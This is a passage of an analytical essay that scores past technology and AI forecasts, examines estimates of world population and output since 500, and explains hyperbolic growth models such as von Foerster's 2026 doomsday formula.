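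This objection seems overstated. The volunteers supplied 3,078 of a possible 3,570 ratings, so the missing ratings cannot have distorted the totals much. Averaging moves disputed statements towards the middle of the scale, and it shrinks the "false" group too, to 32 of the 105 statements. Kurzweil's forecasts for twenty years ahead were mostly wrong by either method.

Forecasters who grade themselves tend to score well. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a blog post by another futurist, reports that a review of 1990s forecasts for 2025 found 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct, even though the review took place well before 2025. An exception is the software engineer Steve Yegge, who scored his own predictions lower than the 4.5 out of 9 Luu had given him.

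Luu also scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%, based on about half of one book, and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. Luu thinks the futurists scored low because they relied on a few big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, and knew their subjects only superficially. Luu thinks Yegge did better because he knew his own industry in depth. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Luu took the futurists from Wikipedia's list but chose the more accurate forecasters from memory, and acknowledges that this could bias the result. Yegge also mostly predicted only five to ten years ahead.

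Luu accuses Karnofsky of grading too generously as well. Arb marked a passage "unambiguously right" although it consists mostly of questions about what computers might do to professional sports, and Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages. Luu would count near misses as misses and drop many of the vague successes. But Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still be well ahead of the professional futurists if the near misses were counted.

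### *The Year 2000* and military forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional forecasting. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that eight panelists rated these forecasts on a five-point scale and judged fewer than half of them good and timely.

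Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. The panel's highest-rated forecasts included inexpensive worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. It gave its lowest ratings to human hibernation, cheap missile defense and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Across the whole list, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications came true, compared with less than half in every other field.

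Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion behind each forecast and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of them. If each forecast had a 90% chance of coming true and the outcomes were independent, about 90 of the 100 should have come true, with a standard deviation of 3. The actual result was about fifteen standard deviations lower. The outcomes were not independent, since one mistaken belief about nuclear technology could make several forecasts wrong, but even a generous allowance for this would not explain the shortfall.

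Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, in which Kahn and Wiener agreed only that each innovation had a "great likelihood" of arriving, perhaps 65% to 90%. He thinks this is less plausible because they also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities and gave them odds as high as five to one, or 83%, so they must have rated the "very likely" innovations above that.

Karnofsky argues instead that forecasters often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and look foolish mainly because they express too much confidence. He is right to separate accuracy from confidence. A forecaster who had given each item on Kahn and Wiener's list a 45% chance would have been right about how many would come true, but would still not have known which ones.

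Some of Kahn and Wiener's mistakes came from assuming that a familiar rate of progress would continue, not simply from a taste for the fantastic. Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large field where they would have expected too little.

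Military forecasts scored higher in a 2018 study by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti. They asked experts to use public information to assess predictions from the 1990s about the technology of 2020. Overall accuracy was about 76%, and forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as weapons. Armed forces pay for much of the technology they expect to use, which may help such predictions come true. Karnofsky mentions another study in which the forecasts' accuracy was 37%, and he warns that neither number means much unless we know how hard the predictions were.

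### Forecasts of artificial intelligence

In 1955, when the field was just beginning, the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined this proposal and four other cases, including Kurzweil's forecasts and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. They concluded that experts had generally been overconfident and that their judgments of when AI would arrive were unreliable.

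The most quoted example comes from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". They were nowhere near it in 1985. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. Kurzweil was much more accurate about chess. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he expected a computer to defeat the world champion by 1998.

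Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge declared a technological singularity inevitable, but added that the process behind it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". In a 1993 paper for NASA, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. In the same paper, he predicted that the means to create such intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. That prediction is harder to score because "means" could refer to fast enough computers, the right methods or a finished system.

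Vinge and Simon are famous, so their forecasts are no more representative than the quotations about electricity too cheap to meter. Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection of AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and current predictions resembled old ones that had already failed. They also separated dated predictions from other kinds, such as the claim that a cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment. Nobody can score such a claim until someone builds that kind of system.

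If forecasters in every decade say "about twenty years", their answer cannot depend much on how close AI really is, so it is equally poor evidence for and against AI arriving in twenty years. The pattern continued in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, where the experts' median year for AGI was 24 years ahead, although they gave a wide range of dates, whereas Simon gave a single deadline.

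More recent forecasts have underestimated progress. In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. The tournament also included some short-range questions, and the institute checked those forecasts in 2025. One question was whether an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and a median date of 2035, while experts gave it an 8.6% chance and a median date of 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025.

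Events that a good forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in every 43 such forecasts. But both groups also underestimated AI on three standard tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 7% to 20%, and experts had given them 21% to 44%. All four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so the misses are closer to one large error than four separate ones. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, though the two groups were about equally accurate across the full set of questions.

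The tournament also bears on a disagreement between Karnofsky and Luu. Karnofsky expects modern forecasts of transformative AI to be more reliable than Asimov's casual remarks because forecasters now survey hundreds of researchers, spend thousands of hours weighing arguments, and state probabilities. Luu replies that such methods add only an appearance of rigor if the crucial inputs are guesses. Luu cites, for example, a model whose probability of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. The two extremes assume no improvement and free, unlimited computing, so the range exaggerates how much a reasonable change in the assumption would change the result. But participants in the 2022 tournament also stated probabilities, and the superforecasters among them had proven their skill, yet they still failed to predict what happened in AI within three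 years.

### Do forecasts tend to be early or late?

Judging by the published scores, forecasters seem mostly to expect things too soon. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also describes forecasts as generally far too optimistic, with exceptions such as computers and wireless telephones, whose success surprised even some of their inventors. Kurzweil's record for 2019 and Simon's forecasts fit this pattern of optimism. Kurzweil also predicted self-driving cars for 2009, which was too early, but they now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

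But a list of predicted inventions can hardly reveal whether forecasters underestimated change. The list loses a point if it says that people will hibernate by 2000 and they don't, but it loses nothing for omitting something important that does arrive. Kahn and Wiener's score would be the same even if they had missed a dozen major technologies. Questions that ask for a date or a quantity are fairer, because the answer can be wrong in either direction.

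Who makes the forecasts also affects whether they predict too much change or too little. Someone who writes a book about the future probably expects an unusual one, and publishers have little reason to publish a book that predicts an ordinary one. The tournament's organizers recruited people to answer set questions, and many of these people had built their reputations forecasting events where things usually stay the same. They underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some climate technologies, including how cheap hydrogen made with clean electricity would become.

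Forecasters can also be too cautious when they rely on a formula. Theodore Modis's forecast that internet use would level off near 72% came from an S-curve, or logistic curve, in which the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the number of users approaches a ceiling:

growth rate = *k* × (1 − share / ceiling)

Here *k* is the growth rate when there are hardly any users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of users grows by 10% a year when half the population is online and by 5% a year when 61% is. The growth rate has halved over 11 percentage points, so a straight line through those two points reaches zero after another 11, at 72%. The calculation assumes a fixed pool of potential users, but smartphones and cheaper connections later reached people who would never have bought a desktop computer, and American use rose well past the supposed ceiling.

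Correcting for earlier mistakes is risky too. The physicist Gerard O'Neill observed that past futurists had underestimated how fast spaceflight would develop, and he tried to avoid their error. According to Luu, he then predicted that many space colonies would exist by about 2010. A simple rule such as "add ten years to every forecast" would have improved Kurzweil's forecasts but worsened those about the Mathematical Olympiad.

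Across all these records, forecasters were more consistently overconfident than early or late. Kahn and Wiener were about 90% sure and were right less than half the time, and the superforecasters were almost 98% sure that AI would not win gold by 2025. Forecasters can correct for this by allowing for both earlier and later dates. The errors also vary by field. Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than those about machines, materials and medicine, and their errors have more often been underestimates. AI is partly an information technology, but the dates predicted for it were too early for decades before they were too late.

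### From gadgets to transformations

Nearly all of these scores concern particular devices or abilities. One commenter on Karnofsky's post doubted that much can be inferred from them about AI systems that could take over scientific research, which would be a far larger change than anything Asimov predicted correctly. Arb's data allow a partial test, because the raters separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about its effects on the economy or culture. Removing the predictions about what technology would be able to do from Karnofsky's totals leaves the following results, again without the ambiguous cases.

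| | Right about what technology could do | Right about its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers were less accurate about the consequences of technology than about its capabilities. Together they were right 51% of the time about capabilities and 35% of the time about consequences. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and predictions about culture may be vaguer and harder to confirm. But an AI transformation is by definition a change in the economy, so the record on consequences is more relevant.

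Dixon's telephone forecast shows that a forecaster can be right about a technology and wrong about its effects. In 1998 he predicted that phone lines would keep getting cheaper, which was roughly correct, and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread, but did not work out that people would then have little use for extra lines. A forecast that AI will raise the growth rate depends on many more such inferences being right.

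Karnofsky thinks even a hit rate like Asimov's would be good enough to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. But a hit rate for gadgets does not carry over to much rarer events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the technologies people discuss arrive on time, and that 45% of those a good forecaster picks do. The forecaster's endorsement then raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:11, a factor of about 3.3. This factor is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the endorsement is if the technology will arrive on time than if it won't. The same endorsement would raise the probability of a transformation from a prior of 1% to about 3%.

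The true factor for any of these forecasters is unknown because, as with the famous predictions, there is nothing to compare their forecasts with. Muehlhauser notes that a 1967 poll of experts on the 100 innovations in *The Year 2000* would have helped to show whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than other informed people.

Poor results on gadgets are not strong evidence against a forecaster's broader claims. Luu admires internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, which included a prediction that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. The memos gave no firm dates, so Luu could not score them like the futurists' predictions, but they described the following decade better than most of the futurists' lists did.

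A forecaster can also get a perfect score by never predicting a big change. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the conservative side against people with extreme opinions. Luu considers this a useful service but points out that the method will not predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan's 100% is the highest score of all these forecasters, but it is very weak evidence of how often transformations happen.

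## How much faster has the world changed since 1500 than from 500 to 1500?

The argument from accelerating change relies on estimates of past population and production. In the series most suited to the question, gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation) roughly tripled between 500 and 1500, then grew about 270-fold by 2019. The average annual growth rate after 1500 was therefore nearly ten times the rate over the previous thousand years. But most of the acceleration came after 1820, and some of the early figures are little more than educated guesses.

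### World population and output since 500

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, lists only two serious attempts to estimate the growth of the world economy over the long run: the work of the economist J. Bradford De Long, and the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison. For population before 1500, Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

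Most of the table below comes from Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which combines McEvedy and Jones's population figures with Maddison's income figures. Roodman's series has no output figure for 1900, so the 1900 row comes from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998), without his adjustment for new kinds of goods. Amounts are in 1990 "international dollars", which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries.

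| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person | Gross world product (billions) | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 190 | $463 | $88 | McEvedy and Jones; income interpolated from Maddison |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | McEvedy and Jones; Maddison |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | Maddison, revised for western Europe |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | Maddison, revised for western Europe |
| 1900 | 1,625 | $1,263 | $2,052 | De Long |
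| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | $36,806 | Maddison |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | Maddison, extended with UN and IMF data |

World Bank figures, which use dollars of 2021, show a further rise of about 18% between 2019 and 2025.

Any two of these figures give an average growth rate:

annual growth rate = (later figure ÷ earlier figure)<sup>1/years</sup> − 1

Suppose population rises from 200 million to 440 million over 1,000 years. The ratio is 2.2, and the thousandth root of 2.2 is about 1.0008, so population grows by about 0.08% a year. The time it takes to double is the number of years divided by the number of doublings:

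doubling time = years ÷ log<sub>2</sub>(later figure ÷ earlier figure)

Growth by a factor of 2.2 over 1,000 years means doubling roughly every 880 years. By contrast, gross world product doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year.

Applying the same formulas to Roodman's series, period by period, gives these rates.

| Period | Population | Output per person | Gross world product | Doubling time of gross world product |
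|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500–1000 | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.06% | 1,120 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27% | 0.04% | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1820–1913 | 0.59% | 0.84% | 1.43% | 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93% | 0.84% | 1.78% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 1.93% | 2.92% | 4.91% | 14 years |
| 1973–2019 | 1.45% | 1.89% | 3.37% | 21 years |

Before 1820, the world economy grew mainly because the population did, a pattern that Maddison's *The World Economy* (2003) calls "largely extensive" growth. Output per person grew no faster between 1500 and 1820 than in the five centuries before, so 1500 is a poor choice of turning point. *The Maddison Project* (2024), the research center GGDC's summary of its latest data, reports that some places had spells of growth before 1820 but that the world economy began to accelerate only afterward.

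The acceleration has stopped, at least for now. World output grew fastest in the quarter-century after 1950 and has grown more slowly since. Part of the reason is that population growth has fallen by half since its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

### How reliable are the early figures?

Maddison has no figure for the world's income between the years 1 and 1000, so Roodman assumed that income per person moved from one of Maddison's figures to the next in proportion to the change in population. About a quarter of the population growth between the years 1 and 1000 had happened by 500, so he put income in 500 about a quarter of the way between the two figures. He acknowledges that this method can go wrong. In his series, income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because the Black Death reduced the population, but historians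 think that average incomes in Europe rose after the plague.

Even Maddison's figures for later dates rest on indirect evidence. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, which reproduces the Maddison Project's description of its methods, says that no official statistics fully cover output before 1900. Researchers mostly infer preindustrial incomes from wages and the size of towns. Only a few governments collected tax records good enough for a direct estimate, as England did in 1086 and Tuscany in 1427. The database now has close to 2,800 preindustrial data points, while Maddison's original had 158 for the years before 1820, but new work can still change the estimates. Revisions for western Europe alone raised the world's estimated income per person in 1500 from $566 to $625.

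De Long estimated early incomes differently. He found that from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more output per person. He assumed the same relationship held earlier and used population growth to estimate income back to one million BC. In a later version of the paper, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he cheerfully described the reasoning as a way to "make data up out of thin air". Preindustrial people with plenty of food and land, such as European settlers in the Americas, roughly doubled their numbers every generation. But world population grew only 0.07% a year from 5000 BC to 1345, so most people must have lived close to the minimum needed to survive.

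That argument is good evidence that people were poor, but much weaker evidence of whether they were getting slightly richer or poorer. Roodman objects that De Long took a relationship from the period when population was escaping the limits of food supply and applied it to the period when those limits still held. The two methods also disagree about the direction of change between the years 1 and 1000. Maddison estimates that income per person fell from $467 to $453, while De Long estimates that it rose from $404 to $494.

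Skeletons provide a check that doesn't depend on either method. De Long cites burial evidence that men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with about 69 inches today. Heights show no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and industrialization. This is consistent with a long period in which better techniques fed more people without making them much better off.

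Estimates of early population look more reliable because they seldom differ by more than 30%. But researchers often copied or adjusted one another's figures, and De Long warns that agreement does not mean the estimates are correct, "just that they are the same". McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky".

Population growth would still have been faster after 1500 than before it even if the population estimates for 500 and 1500 were off by as much as their error ranges allow. Roodman takes these ranges from HYDE, a population database for climate research. They are ±75% for the year 1 and ±25% for 1700, which implies about ±60% for 500 and ±31% for 1500. Medieval growth would be fastest if the true population was 60% below the estimate in 500 and 31% above it in 1500. In that case, population would have grown by 0.2% a year between 500 and 1500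 and by 0.5% a year since. With the errors reversed, it would not have grown between 500 and 1500.

In Roodman's series and the three that De Long published, output grew by 0.08% to 0.11% a year from 500 to 1500 and by 1.0% to 1.4% a year from 1500 to 2000. The later rate is about nine to seventeen times the earlier one, depending on the series. All four series use much the same population figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies would be.

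Much of the spread among the estimates comes from De Long's allowance for new goods. Comparing incomes in constant prices ignores the fact that nobody in 1800 could buy antibiotics or a telephone at any price. De Long estimated that about three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over the two centuries. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and he had no way to measure by how much. Leaving it out probably understates how much growth sped up, though adjusting only the recent period exaggerates it.

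### England, bicycles and the speed of travel

World totals for these centuries are so uncertain that narrower records are useful, and England has some of the best. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870, using a method designed to deal with the effects of plague on wages.

The Black Death shows that wages can rise without technical progress. It cut England's population from 8 million to 4.3 million in three years, and incomes rose by about a third, according to Our World in Data. The survivors had more land each, but they knew no more about farming it than before. The country's total output must have fallen by more than a quarter, since 54% as many people producing 1.33 times as much each gives only 72% of the earlier total. To avoid mistaking such wage rises for technical progress, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson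 allow for the changes in wages that population explains before they estimate productivity.

"When Did Growth Begin? New Estimates of Productivity Growth in England from 1250 to ..." finds no productivity growth before 1600. From 1600 to 1800 productivity grew by about 2% a decade, which would double it in 350 years. Between 1810 and 1860 it grew by 5% a decade, which would double it in about 140 years. England was only one country, and not an especially advanced one in the Middle Ages, but its record agrees with the world figures in showing very slow growth before the modern period.

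The Industrial Revolution looks less abrupt in this account. Output grew much faster, but Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the acceleration to the declining importance of land in production, not to faster productivity growth. As the population grew, the fixed supply of land limited output less than it had before. Population growth also held wages down in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, so many workers gained little at first.

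Prices measured in hours of work show how large the later gains were. An American on the average wage had to work 260 hours to buy a one-speed bicycle in 1895 and 7.2 hours in 1997, according to figures that the charity evaluator GiveWell reproduces from a book by Arnold Kling and Nick Schulz. That is a 36-fold improvement, whereas American output per person rose about sevenfold over the twentieth century. Factory goods like bicycles overstate the general gain, since a haircut still takes about as much of a barber's time as it did in 1895.

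The speed of travel followed a different pattern, with no improvement for more than a thousand years, rapid gains for a century and a half, and then no improvement again. In 500 the fastest way to cross land was on horseback, and that was still true in 1500 and in 1800. Express trains reached 60 miles an hour in the 1840s. By 1960 jet airliners were flying at well over 500 miles an hour, and passengers today fly no faster.

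### The time traveler

The writer Tim Urban illustrates the acceleration with a thought experiment. If George Washington came from 1750 to the present, Urban says, the shock might kill him. But if Washington brought Leonardo da Vinci from 1500 to 1750, Leonardo would probably survive. To cause a fatal shock, Washington would have to bring a hunter-gatherer from before the invention of farming, who had never seen a large crowd, let alone a city, as Knowledge at Wharton reports. Urban calls the interval needed to kill the visitor a "Die Progress Unit". In a version of his essay republished by Gizmodo, it lasts over 100,000 years for hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years once farming began, and a couple of hundred years for someone from 1750.

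A farmer from 500 who woke up in 1500 would probably find that most people still farmed with animals and hand tools and lost many of their children, but one from 1500 who woke up today in almost any city would recognize very little.

Even so, the story understates how much changed in the earlier period. Between 500 and the end of the Song dynasty (960–1279), China gained printed books, paper money, gunpowder weapons and compasses for navigation. By 1500, Europe had gained mechanical clocks, spectacles, cannon that could break down city walls, and printing presses. These inventions did little for the growth rate at the time, but someone from 500 would have noticed them. Religion and language changed too. In 500, Egypt was a largely Christian province of the Roman Empire. By 1500, most Egyptians were Muslims who spoke Arabic, and a villager from 500 might not have understood a prayer or a street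 conversation.

Comparing two dates also hides what happened between them. Maddison's estimates, quoted in Reason's *R.I.P. Angus Maddison*, show western Europe's output per person falling from $599 in the year 1 to $425 in 1000, then rising to $775 by 1500. A comparison of the year 1 with 1500 would show only modest progress.

A count of inventions would miss the social change that followed the Black Death. An essay from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, treats the plague's aftermath as one of the two clearest cases of deep social change within a single lifetime. The other is the industrialization of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Before the plague, English landowners relied on laborers who could not leave. Afterward, Parliament tried to freeze wages and punish people for changing jobs, but the law failed, workers moved to better-paid work, and serfdom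 declined.

How much change the traveler sees depends on where he lands at least as much after 1500 as before. Maddison estimates that Latin America's population fell by half in the sixteenth century, from 17.5 million to 8.6 million, after Europeans brought new diseases and conquered much of the region. He also estimates that output per person in India was slightly lower in 1870 than in 1500. The R Street essay points out that even in England, a day laborer who lived from 1760 to 1820 could have heard of steam engines but still dug ditches the same way all his life.

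Urban's test therefore vividly illustrates the difference in technology and material comfort, which other evidence supports. It does not measure that difference independently, because the person imagining the traveler decides how shocked the traveler will be, and knows today's inventions in detail but medieval ones hardly at all.

### Has life changed less since 1970?

In the richest countries, growth has been steady for a long time. Maddison's estimates put American output per person at $2,455 in 1870 and $31,178 in 2008, an average rise of 1.9% a year. The average was 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1970 and 1.9% from 1970 to 2008. Roodman gives an average of 1.7% for the whole period from 1820. Americans born in 1870 and in 1970 both lived in economies that grew much faster than any medieval one, but income per person did not grow noticeably faster in the second lifetime than in the first.

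World output could still accelerate during that time because population growth sped up and more countries industrialized. Countries that industrialize late can grow very fast by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere. As a result, world output per person in 2019 was $9,663, about the same as in the United States in 1950.

DeBoer goes further and argues in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that meaningful change has slowed. He relies on *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, in which the economist Robert Gordon contrasts the century from 1870 to 1970 with the years since. DeBoer adds a thought experiment in which two Americans each travel fifty years into the future.

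| | 1910s | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies who die in their first year | about 15% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Life expectancy, men | 45–50 | over 65 | 76 |
| Life expectancy, women | 50–55 | about 73 | 81 |
| Homes with electricity | few | the vast majority | almost all |
| Households with a car | most people relied on horses and trains | over 80% | 90% |
| Households with a telephone | 10% | 90% | almost all |

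The traveler from 1910 would leave a home that probably had an outhouse and no refrigerator and arrive in a country with flush toilets, televisions and antibiotics. The traveler from 1960 would find better versions of familiar things. DeBoer grants that information technology has advanced remarkably fast, but doubts that the internet has changed daily life as much as plumbing, electricity and modern medicine did.

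For the United States, this seems right about most of the physical necessities of life. Getting running water matters more to a family than any later improvement to the pipes. But how much change has slowed depends on how one measures it. Of every thousand babies born, about 124 more survived their first year in 1960 than in the 1910s, and only 20 more in 2010 than in 1960. Yet the death rate fell by similar proportions, 83% in the first period and 77% in the second. Parents would presumably care more about the number of children saved. However, growth rates are proportional, so anyone who uses them to show that change has accelerated should not switch to absolute numbers to show that it has slowed, or vice versa.

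American output per person has grown steadily, which also counts against a simple story of decline. If life changed less after 1970, a smaller measured increase in income was not the reason. Gordon and deBoer therefore have to argue that the earlier gains mattered more to people, dollar for dollar, than the later ones. That is plausible, since a household's first refrigerator makes more difference than its third television, but it is a judgment about value that we cannot settle with output figures.

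The comparison also draws mostly on American experience. World output per person in 1960 was $2,764, between the American levels of 1870 and 1900. In much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, electricity, vaccines and motor transport spread mainly after 1960. If deBoer's second traveler had come from a Chinese village, 2010 might have seemed as strange to them as 1960 did to the American from 1910.

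On the available evidence, the world changed far faster in the five centuries after 1500 than in the thousand years before, and no plausible error in the early figures reverses that. Most of the acceleration came between 1820 and the mid-twentieth century, and it reached different countries at very different times. In the United States, economic growth per person has stayed close to 2% a year since 1870, and the world economy has grown more slowly since 1973 than in the two decades before.

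## Does the long-run growth record point to another acceleration?

Past accelerations in growth make another more likely only if whatever caused them can still operate. One proposed cause is that a larger population or economy produces more new ideas and so grows faster. If the percentage growth rate keeps rising with size, growth is hyperbolic, and its curve reaches infinity on a particular date. Two well-known curves of this kind reach infinity in 2026 and 2047.

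### Why the curve reaches infinity

If *N* is the size of the population or economy, the rule is

growth rate = *s* × *N*<sup>*B*</sup>

Here *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is always *s*, which is ordinary exponential growth. The easiest case to solve is when *B* is 1, where doubling the size doubles the growth rate.

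1. The amount added each year is the growth rate times the size, so d*N*/d*t* = *s* × *N*<sup>2</sup>.
2. By the rules of calculus, the reciprocal 1/*N* changes at a rate of −(d*N*/d*t*)/*N*<sup>2</sup>, which is −*s*.
3. So 1/*N* falls by the same amount every year, in a straight line. If the starting size is *N*<sub>0</sub>, it reaches zero after 1/(*s* × *N*<sub>0</sub>) years.
4. As 1/*N* approaches zero, *N* grows beyond any limit.

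Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy is growing by 1% a year. At a constant 1% it would take 70 years to double, but its growth speeds up along the way, so it takes 50. The next doubling starts at 2% a year and takes 25 years, and the one after that takes 12.5. The sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … never exceeds 100, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century.

For other values of *B*, each doubling takes 2<sup>−*B*</sup> times as long as the one before. With *B* at 0.55, for example, each takes 68% as long. Doubling times that keep shrinking by a fixed proportion add up to a finite total, so any positive *B* leads to infinity in a finite time.

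Growth can speed up forever without ever reaching infinity, however, as in a model by the demographer Ronald Lee that Roodman describes. In the simplest case, the growth rate rises by the same amount with each doubling. The doubling times then shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum has no upper limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. Over a few centuries of rough data, such a curve could look much like one that does, so a forecast of infinity comes partly from the choice of formula.

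### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They reasoned that most animal populations grow more slowly when crowded, because the animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. Humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might instead become better at overcoming natural hazards.

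To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out of the calculation any that seemed merely to repeat another. The best fit was

*N* = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / τ<sup>0.99</sup>

where τ is the number of years left until late 2026. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the case solved above. The estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7%. The three authors calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

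The fit gave a date of 2026.87, with a margin of five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the date "was a joke".

In the middle of 2000, τ was 26.37 years. Raised to the power of 0.99, that is 25.5, so the formula gives a world population of 179 billion divided by 25.5, or 7.0 billion. The table shows the same calculation for other dates. The actual figure for 1500 is Maddison's estimate, and the one for 2026 is a United Nations projection from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

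| Date | Years left (τ) | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 526.9 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 17% too low |
| Mid-1960 | 66.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| Mid-2000 | 26.4 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 15% too high |
| Mid-2016 | 10.4 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 2.4 times too high |
| Mid-2026 | 0.4 | 479 | 8.3 | 58 times too high |

For more than thirty years the formula predicted population well, and if anything its estimates were too low. The website of the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists his 1987 follow-up, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter in about 1993. *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots later data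 against the curve, shows the two diverging from around 2000.

The growth rate had departed from the formula long before that. Under the formula, population grows by 0.99/τ a year, which reaches 2.1% in about 1980 and keeps climbing. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell, so by 1980 it was below the formula's rate. But the rapid growth of the 1960s had put the total population ahead of the formula, and that lead took more than a decade to disappear, so anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the failure late.

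About 8.3 billion people were alive when the day passed. Population is growing by about 0.8% a year, and the United Nations expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the current population at 8.2 billion and the peak at 10.6 billion in 2092.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought only deliberate control could stop population growth. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social thermostat that would hold the average family to just over two children, and expected setting it up to be extraordinarily difficult. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and now have 2.3, so the world has come close to the proposed target without any worldwide mechanism. Cohen concludes that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

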